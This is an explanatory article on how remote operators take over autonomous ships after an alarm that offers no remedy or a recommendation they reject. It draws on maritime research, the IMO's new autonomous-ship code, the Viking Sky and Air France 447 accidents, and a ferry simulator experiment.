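# Human takeover when automation raises an alarm without a remedy or disagrees with the operator

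## How a supervised ship passes a problem to a person

Human takeover is the switch from automatic to human control. It is needed in supervisory control, where automation runs a task while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. Cockpits, drone control stations and, more recently, ships without crews use this arrangement. A takeover starts with the first sign of a hazard and ends with the person's own manoeuvre. Its difficulty depends largely on whether the automation proposes a remedy that the person finds sensible. The hard cases are those in which the automation raises an alarm and proposes nothing, or proposes an action that the person thinks is wrong.

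*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes an invented encounter. An operator is on duty in a remote operation centre, a control room (usually ashore) from which people supervise or steer vessels. A chime sounds and a warning screen for one of the ships appears on the large display. The warning screen has an orange border, which means no manual action is necessary. An icon shows that another ship on the port (left) bow is close enough for a possible collision and has the duty to keep clear. The screen also shows a short analysis, the weather and a recommended manoeuvre, which is a round turn to starboard (right). A red pie chart counts down to when the ship will make the turn by itself. The operator can let the countdown finish, click on a different track or, as a last resort, take manual control.

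The duty to keep clear comes from the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel and must keep out of the way. The other is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its movements. Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel may act once it is clear that the give-way vessel is not keeping out of the way, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. The supervised ship in Porathe's example is the stand-on vessel, so much of the difficulty is timing. Turning too soon breaks the rule and may spoil the other ship's manoeuvre, but a turn made too late is useless. In fog, these roles no longer apply and Rule 19, on restricted visibility, applies instead, which is one reason for showing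 the weather on the screen.

The rules give no distances or times. They call for action that is "early and substantial", taken "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship. Porathe, in *Safety of autonomous shipping*, asks whether collision-avoidance software can safely interpret such words, or whether the rules need numbers. Because the wording is vague, an operator ashore and a program can both apply the right rule correctly and still differ on when to turn. The software may also rate a close, exact pass as efficient when the officer on the other ship's bridge would find it provocative.

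### The person ashore

Companies already supervise vessels in this way. Ocean Infinity runs several vessels at a time from one onshore control centre for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Haagensen (2026), one of the company's executives, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that operators there monitor activity and intervene when required. In September 2026 OMS Group, whose survey arm maps routes for subsea cables, opened a centre in Singapore to supervise its long-range uncrewed survey vessels. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), citing the company's announcement, reports that OMS employs certified master mariners to pilot the vessels.

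One operator may supervise several ships. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships in which Porathe took part, envisaged six per operator on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably one during mooring. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) reviewed the problems researchers expected in such a control room and found four recurring concerns: information overload, loss of situation awareness, fading skill and boredom. The same watch can produce both boredom and overload, when hours of quiet are followed by a screen full of data about a ship the operator has not been thinking about. Situation awareness means knowing what is around the vessel, what it means and what will happen next. An officer on a bridge builds it up continuously by looking out of the window, but an operator with six ships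 may have to build it from nothing after an alarm sounds.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator intervenes only when needed. A supervisor can be a backup operator, who keeps evaluating the navigational information and decides whether to take over, or a passive-control operator, who stands by until the system explicitly requests help. The backup operator is well placed to notice that the automation is about to make a mistake, while the passive-control operator depends on the alarm and any information that comes with it.

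### Five ways an encounter can go

Research on autonomous ships long concentrated on sensors and avoidance algorithms and neglected the human tasks. In *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019) broke collision avoidance down into the tasks of the people in the control centre, classified those tasks using a model of human cognition, and identified the failures that could follow from each. There are five cases, because what the operator has to do depends on who detects the hazard and what happens to the solution. The table applies them to the ship on the port bow.

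| Case | How Porathe's encounter would run | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the hazard and the operator accepts its solution | The operator checks the starboard turn and lets it go ahead | A check and consent |
| The system detects the hazard and the operator rejects its solution | The operator thinks the turn will put the ship in the path of a third vessel | Grounds for refusing, a better manoeuvre, and an override in time |
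| The system detects the hazard and offers no solution | The chime sounds and the screen shows the other ship, with no recommended turn | The choice of manoeuvre and its execution |
| Only the operator detects the hazard | The sensors miss the other ship and the operator spots it on a camera | Everything, from detection onwards |
| Nobody detects the hazard | No chime sounds and nobody is looking | Nothing; only the other ship can prevent the collision |

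Takeover is hard when the operator rejects the system's solution or the system offers none. In the second case, the operator receives a bare alarm, which is an alert that something is wrong or a request to take over, without a proposed action. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes uncrewed vessels that rely on such requests. They navigate by themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support. The alarm shows the operator where to look, but the operator must still find out how the two ships are moving, decide which rule applies, choose a manoeuvre that is safe for everyone nearby, and carry it out.

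An operator rejects a solution when they disagree with the automation's recommendation. They have a recommendation to work from, but also more to do than when an alarm comes without a solution. They need an alternative manoeuvre and a reason to believe it is better, and the automation may have data they have missed. They must then override the recommendation, usually by taking manual control.

If a recommendation comes with a countdown, an operator who is still thinking when it ends has in effect agreed to the recommendation. After an alarm without a recommendation, no plan is waiting to run, so hesitation uses up the time in which a manoeuvre would still help. In Porathe's view, the ship must have something safe to do on its own, because communication links fail and requests for help will sometimes go unanswered. Porathe also holds that the automation should never simply give up and hand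 the ship to an unprepared operator.

### Where the automation stops

Dividing control into stages makes the difference between an alarm and a recommendation precise. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, names four stages in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. Automation can take over any of these.

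In Porathe's encounter, radar and cameras first gather the information. Second, software works out that the other ship is crossing, that it should give way, and that a collision is possible. Third, the software chooses a starboard turn, and fourth, the ship makes the turn. With a bare alarm, the automation stops after the second stage and leaves the choice and the action to the person. With a recommendation, it stops after the third and acts only when the operator approves or a countdown ends.

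The stages also show that an operator and the system can disagree for two reasons. The system's analysis may be wrong, for instance because it has mistaken a fishing vessel with its nets out for an ordinary motor vessel, to which different duties apply. Or the analysis may be right, but the system may have chosen a poor response to it. Both errors appear on the screen as a proposed turn that the operator disagrees with, and the operator is unlikely to tell them apart without also seeing the analysis.

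An older scale, proposed by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, has ten levels of automation. At the seventh, the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, hold that the human is effectively in control up to level six, and they count even a bare right of veto as operator control. That may be right in law, but in a control room a veto is useful only if the operator has the time and understanding to use it. An operator who needs four minutes to make sense of the traffic has very little control if the countdown lasts two minutes.

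A near-disaster on a crewed ship shows what happens without the veto. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the diesel generators of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Each cleared within seconds, and the ship sailed on into a storm off the Norwegian coast. That afternoon the generators shut down one after another, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion with 1,373 people on board. The engineers got generators running again after roughly half an hour, by which time the ship had drifted to within about its own length of grounding.

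Porathe, who wrote before the final accident report was out, believes that an automatic system shut down the engines to protect them, without giving anyone a chance to judge whether this was a good place to stop. Porathe also presumes that the engine crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. If so, the crew met both hard cases in one day, first alarms that offered no remedy and then an automatic action they would surely have refused. Porathe proposes a button that defers the shutdown and keeps the oil pressure in view. Deferring the shutdown might have damaged the engines, but the ship was only half an hour from sheltered water.

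### Degrees of autonomy and the new ship code

The IMO's best-known description of autonomous ships does not deal with any of this directly. In 2018 its Maritime Safety Committee defined four degrees of autonomy for a review of existing rules:

- Degree one: a ship with automated processes and decision support, and with seafarers on board.
- Degree two: a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
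- Degree three: a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship.

A supervised ship is hard to place on this list because it steers itself, which suggests degree four, but a person ashore can take the helm, which suggests degree three. Zhang and colleagues point out that even at degree four, people monitor the ship and support its control. Control can also switch several times on one voyage. For degree two alone, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, found 11 situations in published guidelines in which control switches between the navigation system, the operators ashore and the seafarers on board.

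Rødseth and Wennersberg would drop the scale of autonomy. They argue that autonomy is either present or absent, depending on the conditions, and that whether the crew is on board or ashore changes only how long a person needs to respond. An ordinary autopilot, in their example, is autonomous on an empty sea, where the operator can trust it for a good while ahead, but merely automatic among obstacles, where someone has to keep checking whether it is still safe. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, it is autonomous again until the alert goes off. On this account, a well-timed alarm is part of what makes a ship autonomous. The argument is persuasive for navigation, though it relies heavily on the alarm and on the person who answers it.

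The code that the IMO has now adopted uses "modes of operation" in its definitions instead of degrees of autonomy. Functions are autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode may change between phases of a voyage. The code defines override broadly as any taking of control from an autonomous or remote system, so taking the helm after an alarm that offers no remedy would count. In the study of disagreements, the word has a narrower meaning, which is rejecting a recommendation.

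The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that the code applies to cargo ships and is not mandatory, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July 2026. The committee is due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 for the period of gathering experience that follows. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. Under the code, operators should get "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, but it does not quantify either.

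### Measuring a takeover

Experiments often use three measures. Available time is the time from when the hazard appears until harm can no longer be avoided. Takeover time is the time from when the hazard appears until the operator switches to manual control. Takeover quality is how safe the situation is at that switch, measured, for example, by the distance to other vessels.

Suppose two ships approach each other at a combined 20 knots. The hazard appears when they are 6 nautical miles apart, and a turn must begin by 1 mile to help. The ships cover the 5 miles between in 15 minutes, which is the available time. If the alarm sounds at 3 miles, 9 minutes have already gone. An operator who takes manual control 4 minutes after the alarm has a takeover time of 13 minutes and takes over at about 1.7 miles, with 2 minutes left to begin the turn. The operator responded fairly quickly, but the late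 alarm had used up most of the available time. Measuring takeover time from the alarm would leave out those first 9 minutes.

Rødseth and Wennersberg turn this into a condition for safe design. They call the longest time an operator needs to gain enough situation awareness to control the ship the maximum response time, T<sub>MR</sub>. The shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator is the minimum deadline, T<sub>DL</sub>. The automation may be in charge only while

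T<sub>DL</sub> > T<sub>MR</sub>.

If the crew sleeps at night with nobody ashore as backup, and needs 20 minutes to respond, the automation must detect problems more than 20 minutes ahead. Rødseth and Wennersberg think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. They consider it very likely that an operator already at work in a remote operation centre would respond in less than a minute, based partly on experiments with car drivers. Porathe, however, expects the response to take minutes if the operator has been busy with another vessel.

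The condition protects the operator only against problems that the automation can predict. It suits an alarm without a remedy, where the system has detected that it is reaching its limits. In a disagreement, the system may not have detected any such limit. It predicts that the planned turn will work, so nothing triggers an early call for help, and the operator gets only as much time as the countdown or the approaching ship allows.

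Takeover time is also an incomplete measure, because it ends when the operator switches to manual control, while the takeover continues until the manoeuvre. Suppose an operator takes the joystick at the first chime, then spends three minutes working out which way to turn, during which the ship has no plan. That operator will still score very well on both takeover time and distance, because both are measured at the switch.

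## What the operator must do after an alarm that proposes nothing

If the chime sounds in Porathe's encounter but no recommended turn appears, the operator has nine things to do before the danger passes. The table lists them in their usual order, though in practice operators move back and forth between them. For example, an operator who notices a third vessel just before turning has to look at the traffic and choose again.

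| Step | What the operator starts from | What the step produces | How it fails | What a recommendation would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | A chime or a coloured flag | Attention on the alarm | The operator is busy with another ship, or hears so many alarms that one more means little | Nothing |
| Find the vessel and the hazard | The alarm message and the list of ships | One ship and one threat to it | The operator opens the wrong display, or the message is too vague | Shortens the step, if the recommendation names both |
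| Rebuild situation awareness | Radar, chart, cameras, weather | A picture of the traffic now and in the next few minutes | Information is missing or out of date | Little, because the operator needs the same picture to check the recommendation |
| Judge the risk | That picture and the COLREGs | A view on whether to act, and how soon | The operator misjudges the time left or applies the wrong rule | Gives the operator a judgement to check |
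| Think of possible actions | The risk, the room to manoeuvre, knowledge of the ship | A few manoeuvres that might work | Only one comes to mind, or none | Removes the step, unless the operator rejects the recommendation |
| Choose one | Those manoeuvres | A plan | The operator hesitates or overlooks another vessel | Reduces the choice to accepting or rejecting |
| Switch mode | The plan and the control panel | Manual control | The operator believes the switch has worked when it has not | Removes the step, if the operator accepts |
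| Steer | A joystick, or a new course and speed | An order to the rudder and engines | The turn is too timid, or goes the wrong way | Removes the step, if the operator accepts |
| Wait for the hull to respond | The order | A change of course or speed | The order came too late, or the operator adds a second one before the first has taken effect | Nothing |

A recommendation therefore saves work mainly in the later steps, and only for an operator who accepts it. In the middle steps, it lets the operator check a plan instead of making one. Checking is usually quicker, but it saves less time if the operator must first work out the whole situation from scratch.

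### From the chime to a picture of the traffic

The MUNIN project tried out these early steps in a mock-up of a remote operation centre. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, put four master mariners and a ship's engineer through five scenarios over two days. Each operator watched six simulated ships on six dashboards. A dashboard had nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant that something needed attention, and red meant that the operator had to investigate and correct the problem immediately. A red flag on the panel marked "Sailing" showed which ship was in trouble and the general kind of trouble, but the operator had to open deeper layers of the display to learn more. In the collision scenario, the red flag appeared because another ship had failed to follow the COLREGs.

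Problems began at the first step. One operator missed an alarm while juggling several tasks and focusing on one part of the display. "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it," a participant said. Sometimes no alarm appeared when one should have, and badly set thresholds delayed others, so participants felt they didn't have enough time to react.

Operators who had found the right ship struggled to work out how bad the situation was. They had no camera pictures or engine sounds from the vessel, and could not feel it move. A red flag did not show how far a value had gone past its limit or how fast it was changing. One participant did not sense any urgency until events were moving quickly. The operators spent more time investigating the problem than dealing with it.

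The centre's chain of command added a further delay. An operator could ask for help through a supervisor, and the captain on duty would then make the final decision. In the collision scenario, the operator delayed asking for help because he believed he could resolve the situation himself. "I called the captain late," he said. The captain had not been following the ship and had to build situation awareness from the operator's account and the shared screens, repeating steps the operator had already gone through while the other ship approached.

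Man and colleagues tested five participants with about three hours of preparation, so their study cannot establish how often such failures would occur, and they give no takeover times. They acknowledge that faults in the unfinished software affected performance, but participants lacked a sense of urgency largely because of what the flags were designed to show. They conclude that alarm thresholds suited to a ship's bridge may be wrong for a control room ashore, where people need more time to understand the situation.

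In *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz consider a ship that navigates by itself, with nautical officers on board and available to take over the watch. They regard a highly advanced interface as essential, because even an officer on board has to retrieve all the necessary information before managing the takeover.

Judging the risk can also require knowledge that radar does not supply. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diver-down flag. An avoidance program may register the flag as a small object with plenty of clear water around it, but a mariner knows it means there are people in the water. If the alarm reports only an unfamiliar object, the operator must recognise the flag and remember what it means.

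### From a picture to a manoeuvre

Once the operator understands the encounter with the ship on the port bow, they can hold course and speed a little longer, sound five short blasts to signal doubt about the other ship's intentions, slow down, or turn to starboard. A turn to port is a poor option because Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel to avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side if circumstances allow. An operator under pressure may choose the first action that comes to mind without checking whether another vessel is in the way.

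A recommended turn would spare the operator this search, but it can create other difficulties. In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided the task into gathering information, deciding and acting, and rated the possible human errors in each stage. They identified poorly coordinated interaction between human and computer during the decision stage as a pivotal factor. The ratings are based on expert opinion and a risk model, so they show where specialists expect trouble, not how often it happens. They do suggest that displaying a computer's proposal will not by itself make the decision easy.

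Even the switch to manual control can go wrong. The MUNIN ships had several modes, among them autonomous, remote control and fail-to-safe, and the dashboard had a separate indicator for the active mode. An operator who gives a steering order while the ship is still in autonomous mode may lose seconds wondering why nothing has happened.

After that, the ship needs time to turn. The IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship to travel up to two and a half times its own length before 10 degrees of rudder has changed its heading by 10 degrees. For a ship 200 metres long at 15 knots, that is 500 metres and about 65 seconds. No display or training can shorten this wait, so the operator has to allow for it when deciding how long to keep thinking.

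### The time budget

The takeover works only if all the steps fit into the available time:

T<sub>alarm</sub> + T<sub>notice</sub> + T<sub>find</sub> + T<sub>picture</sub> + T<sub>judge</sub> + T<sub>think</sub> + T<sub>choose</sub> + T<sub>switch</sub> + T<sub>steer</sub> + T<sub>hull</sub> < T<sub>available</sub>

T<sub>alarm</sub> is the delay between the appearance of the hazard and the alarm, which the operator cannot affect. The terms from T<sub>alarm</sub> to T<sub>switch</sub> add up to the takeover time. T<sub>hull</sub> is the time the ship takes to respond, and the available time ends at the last moment when that response can still prevent harm. The sum is a simplification because an operator can look at a camera while thinking about the next move, and may have to repeat a step.

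If a 7-metre boat heads straight for a stopped 8.4-metre ferry at 5 knots (2.57 metres per second), it is 51 metres away twenty seconds before contact and 154 metres away sixty seconds before. The dimensions come from an experiment with a small ferry. If a takeover counts as safe only when the boat is at least 15.4 metres away, which is the sum of the two lengths, the operator cannot use the last 6 seconds, when the boat is closer than that. This leaves about 14 of the 20 seconds, or 54 of the 60.

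Suppose also that the alarm sounds as soon as the boat appears, 20 seconds before contact. If the operator takes 2 seconds to notice the alarm, 6 to study the cameras, 4 to decide which way to move and 1 to switch to manual control, they take over after 13 seconds. That leaves one second to spare, which a single glance at another ferry's screen would use up.

The operator has less than 14 seconds, because the ferry also needs time to get out of the way. Suppose, for illustration, that it accelerates at 0.1 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, it moves ½ × 0.1 × t² metres in t seconds. In the 6 seconds left after a takeover at 15.4 metres, it would move 1.8 metres. It would need 13 seconds to move its own length, so it would have to start while the boat was still 33 metres away. That would leave only 7 of the 20 seconds for everything that comes before the ferry starts to move. With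 60 seconds to contact, 47 would remain, nearly seven times as long, because the ferry would still need only 13.

The ship can also gain time by acting cautiously on its own while the operator gets ready. Christensen and colleagues built a system in which a vision-language model, an AI that interprets images and text together, analyses the camera view after an alert. It selects one short movement from a set of paths that stay on clear water, or holds the vessel in place, and the operator can override it immediately with a joystick. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. Ten seconds would still be half of the ferry operator's 20, so the method suits hazards that develop more slowly than this one.

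### How long people take

Researchers have only begun to measure how long takeovers take on ships. Christensen and colleagues cite first results from Shyshova and colleagues (2024) for highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers will last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In the ferry example, a boat that appeared 20 seconds before contact would hit the ferry before the operator had control. One that appeared 60 seconds before contact would still be about 103 metres away after 20 seconds.

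*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, studies takeover on merchant ships through a situation that arises on ordinary voyages, when a junior officer on watch calls the master to the bridge because there is trouble. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running itself, and the master must take over without knowing in advance what is wrong. Of the 47 master mariners who answered the online survey, published in 2025, 38 had received emergency calls, on average about 11 times in their careers.

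The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. They recalled taking control after an average of 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency, when they had 10.3 minutes to avert the hazard. In their most stressful emergency, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. Wróbel and colleagues presume that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call, and learn how urgent it is only when they arrive.

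On average, the masters had about five minutes to spare even in the most stressful cases. But nine of the 47 estimated a slower emergency response of five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. The longest estimate was 10 minutes, more than the average time available in a stressful emergency. For this reason, Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition for safe design uses the longest response time. The masters' years of service had practically no correlation with the response times they reported.

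The survey also asked masters how useful the bridge alarms had been. In the 37 most stressful cases, they rated the alarms and automatic messages effective in 18, partly effective in 8 and ineffective in 11. They rated the junior officer's handover effective in 27 and ineffective in one. A colleague can answer questions and mention things that no sensor measures. The three-minute figure is therefore an uncertain guide to a remote operation centre. The operator there is already at the console, which saves the walk to the bridge, but has no colleague on the vessel to explain what has happened and may have only the alarm. The figures also come from memory and a small sample, as the researchers point out, so they indicate a scale of minutes and cannot set a limit for any particular ship.

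Car drivers respond much faster than operators ashore. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across earlier studies, whose own averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. This time runs from the request to take over until the first deliberate steering or braking, so it excludes any delay before the request. A driver has only one vehicle to control and can see its surroundings through the windscreen. Braking is often a reasonable first response, and it works at once. An operator ashore may have to find the right ship, understand its surroundings through instruments, and then choose a manoeuvre that other ships can interpret under the COLREGs.

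In the driving studies, the time drivers take to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands back on the wheel, is about the same across situations. The time until they control the car deliberately varies more. If the same holds at sea, a more convenient joystick will save little time, and most of the extra time will go into understanding and deciding.

Porathe's estimate of minutes and Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of less than a minute may suit different situations. The inland-vessel result fits the shorter estimate for a simple case. Minutes look more realistic when the operator has six ships to watch and a captain to brief, as in the MUNIN trials.

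Earlier alarms help only up to a point. Liang and colleagues note that drivers can think a very early takeover request is a false alarm, which is dangerous if they therefore don't respond. On the *Viking Sky*, engineers ignored alarms that came hours before the emergency.

### *Viking Sky*: hours of warning and then a thousand alarms

The official account of the cruise ship's blackout is the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) report *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024). It differs from the early accounts in some details. It records 1,374 people on board and four alarms for low lubricating oil levels that morning, not 18. The first alarm came at 05:02, almost nine hours before the ship lost power.

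All four alarms concerned the oil tank under one of the diesel generators. The engineer on watch acknowledged them and did nothing further, and each disappeared from the screen within a minute. The crew no longer trusted these alarms because they depended on remote level sensors that often disagreed with measurements by hand. An engineer had also measured the tanks by hand that morning and considered the levels normal. But the company had never told the crew the minimum level, so they had no figure to compare the measurements with.

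The engineers could tell from the alarms that a particular tank was low, but nothing on the alarm screen marked this as more important than the roughly 200 other alarms in the two morning watches. An alarm for a refrigerator door left open had the same priority as one for an engine shutting down through loss of oil pressure. The system did not group related alarms or give guidance on how to respond. An international performance standard covered bridge alarms but not engine-room alarms. The crew had to work out for themselves that the alarms were genuine and that an oil level that caused no trouble in calm water could be too low in a storm. As the ship pitched and rolled, the suction pipe openings came out of the oil and drew in air.

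At 13:37 one generator's oil pressure fell and the system began to shift its load to the others. The engineer acknowledged the alarms, which again cleared within a minute. At 13:45 two of the three working generators shut down. The alarms for low oil pressure, which had caused the shutdowns, appeared about eight seconds later, after some 50 others. The engineers restarted one generator, but by 13:58 all three had stopped. About 1,000 alarms registered in the next ten seconds.

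The remedy was to pump oil into the tanks before trying to restart the engines. The engineers began this about 14 minutes after the blackout, while the ship drifted towards the shore at around 4 knots. Restarting took longer because they had to reset the shutdown alarm both at the engine and in the control room, in the right order, and several attempts failed. It took 39 minutes from the blackout to get both propulsion motors running.

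NSIA attributes only part of the delay to the alarm system. Red symbols on the engine displays had shown the low oil pressure since the first shutdowns, 13 minutes before the blackout. The investigators think the engineers, under stress, may have concentrated on restarting the engines instead of finding out why they had stopped. The crew had also never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator.

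If the alarm had come with a recommendation to top up the oil, the crew would not have had to search for a remedy. But the recommendation might not have persuaded them that morning, because it would have relied on the sensors they had stopped trusting. The crew had no trouble noticing the alarms. When an oil alarm sounded the day before the accident, the engineer on watch acknowledged it in two seconds.

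### Air France 447: a correct diagnosis without a procedure

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had only minutes to respond. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official final report of July 2012, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure air pressure so that computers can work out airspeed. The flight control system rejected the unreliable data, as its designers intended. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The captain had just left the cockpit for a rest, and the co-pilot who was flying immediately said that he had the controls.

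Measured only by takeover time, this was an excellent response. The cockpit alerts showed the crew that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off, and that the flight controls had changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. These were consequences of the blocked probes, but the first messages did not name that cause or the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots hold a known nose angle and thrust setting while they troubleshoot the instruments.

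The crew therefore had to connect several symptoms to one fault, then recall the procedure for that fault. The second co-pilot identified the fault eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when he said that they had lost the speeds. He then read out the messages on the screen in a disorganised way. Neither co-pilot called for the "Unreliable IAS" (indicated airspeed) procedure, according to accident investigators quoted by the aviation news site AVweb. The co-pilots had no training in that procedure at high altitude.

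Meanwhile, the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. At 02:10:51 a continuous stall warning began, meaning the wings were close to losing the lift that kept the aircraft up. It sounded for 54 seconds while the pilot kept pulling the nose up. Then the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged by the warning alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

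Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines had already reported to Airbus 16 incidents in cruise on A330s and the related A340s that may have involved blocked probes. Airbus rated the sudden loss of speed indications as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic" on the certification scale, on the principle that crews received training in the procedure. Both co-pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but not for the altitude where they now needed it.

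## A ferry experiment with and without a warning

A simulator can isolate the effect of an alarm by repeating the same emergency with and without it, which accident reports cannot do. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and their partners did this with a small autonomous ferry. They recruited 32 people, half of them professional navigators and half regular players of video games. While each participant was supervising the ferry, the researchers sent a boat towards it.

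Two papers report the experiment. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what went wrong in the takeovers and how often. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of intervention. Each participant first completed a "handover", in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the operator, and then a "takeover", in which the operator had to detect the event. Both are takeovers in the wider sense, because both involve a switch to manual control.

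### The ferry that stops for one boat

Participants supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a ferry that NTNU built between 2019 and 2021 to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim and tested there for three weeks in 2022. The copy had the same shape and inertia as the real ferry. Participants had a map of the whole canal, a close-up of the water around each ferry, and a main view for steering, which also showed the ferry's speed and notifications about such things as docking. They used a control panel to switch the ferry between autonomous and manual control, and a joystick to steer it.

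Each trial began with the ferry crossing back and forth by itself at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry detected it and slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat coming along the canal at about 5 knots. The software could handle one boat on a collision course but not two. If the operator did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry.

Stopping for the first boat was sensible, but it created the danger from the second. Stopping is unsafe in this scenario, even though it might seem an easy way for a small ferry to provide the safe fallback that Porathe asks for.

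In half of the conditions, a takeover request appeared in a yellow box among the notifications when the two-boat situation arose. Cheng and colleagues call this a "pre-warning" and don't mention any proposed manoeuvre, so as they describe it, it was an alarm without a remedy. In the other half, the operator had to notice the second boat unaided. In terms of the five cases that Ramos and colleagues set out, the experiment therefore compares a hazard that the system detects but cannot solve with one that only the operator can detect.

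The experiment tested a bare alarm under favourable conditions. The researchers made sure that participants could see and hear the request, required them to keep watching the screens, and assumed that everyone had noticed the request. This rules out the kind of missed alarm seen in the MUNIN trials. The request also came as soon as the hazard arose, without the delay that in practice reduces the time available to respond.

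### Five factors

Cheng and colleagues varied five factors, each at two levels. To see which ones affected takeover time, they used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter inside them. They treated an effect as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect.

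| Factor | The two levels | p-value for takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 20 or 60 seconds | Below 0.0001 |
| Warning | Takeover request on or off | 0.0072 |
| Task complexity | One ferry and fewer than ten boats, or three ferries and fifteen boats | 0.0353 |
| Boredom | 5 or 30 minutes of watching before the hazard | 0.1561 |
| Experience | Navigator or gamer | 0.9937 |

The researchers set the available time by choosing where the second boat started, and measured takeover time from when that boat left its berth. They called a takeover "timely" if the operator switched to manual control before a collision. This standard is generous because an operator who pressed the button one second before impact would meet it.

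The very low p-value for available time is hard to interpret. An operator with 60 seconds can wait 40 seconds before taking over, which is longer than the whole period available to an operator with 20 seconds. If the test compared takeover times in seconds, the two groups would probably differ even if both handled the hazard equally well. The share of timely takeovers is a clearer measure of how well each group handled it.

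### How many people are behind each number

With 60 seconds, every operator took over in time, with or without a warning and with one ferry or three. With 20 seconds, an operator with one ferry and a warning always took over in time. Either removing the warning or adding two more ferries reduced the share of timely takeovers to 0.75, and doing both reduced it to zero.

These shares come from very few people. Cheng and colleagues do not give the number of trials in each of the eight conditions, but it was not four in each, because that would produce six collisions before takeover and they report ten. We can work out the numbers from their other figures if we assume one trial for each of the 32 participants. Ten collisions before takeover leave 22 trials in which someone took control in time. The published shares for what happened next, in eighths and sixths, fit only if 14 of those 22 had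 60 seconds available. That leaves eight timely takeovers among the 18 trials with 20 seconds, and only one set of whole numbers matches the published shares.

| Available time | Ferries | Warning | Share of timely takeovers | Trials, as deduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | On | 1 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | One | Off | 0.75 | 4 |
| 20 seconds | Three | On | 0.75 | 4 |
| 20 seconds | Three | Off | 0 | 8 |
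| 60 seconds | One | On | 1 | 14 across all four 60-second conditions |
| 60 seconds | One | Off | 1 | |
| 60 seconds | Three | On | 1 | |
| 60 seconds | Three | Off | 1 | |

The perfect score for one ferry with a warning therefore comes from two people. The zero score is better supported than it would have been with equal groups, because it comes from eight people, all of whom failed.

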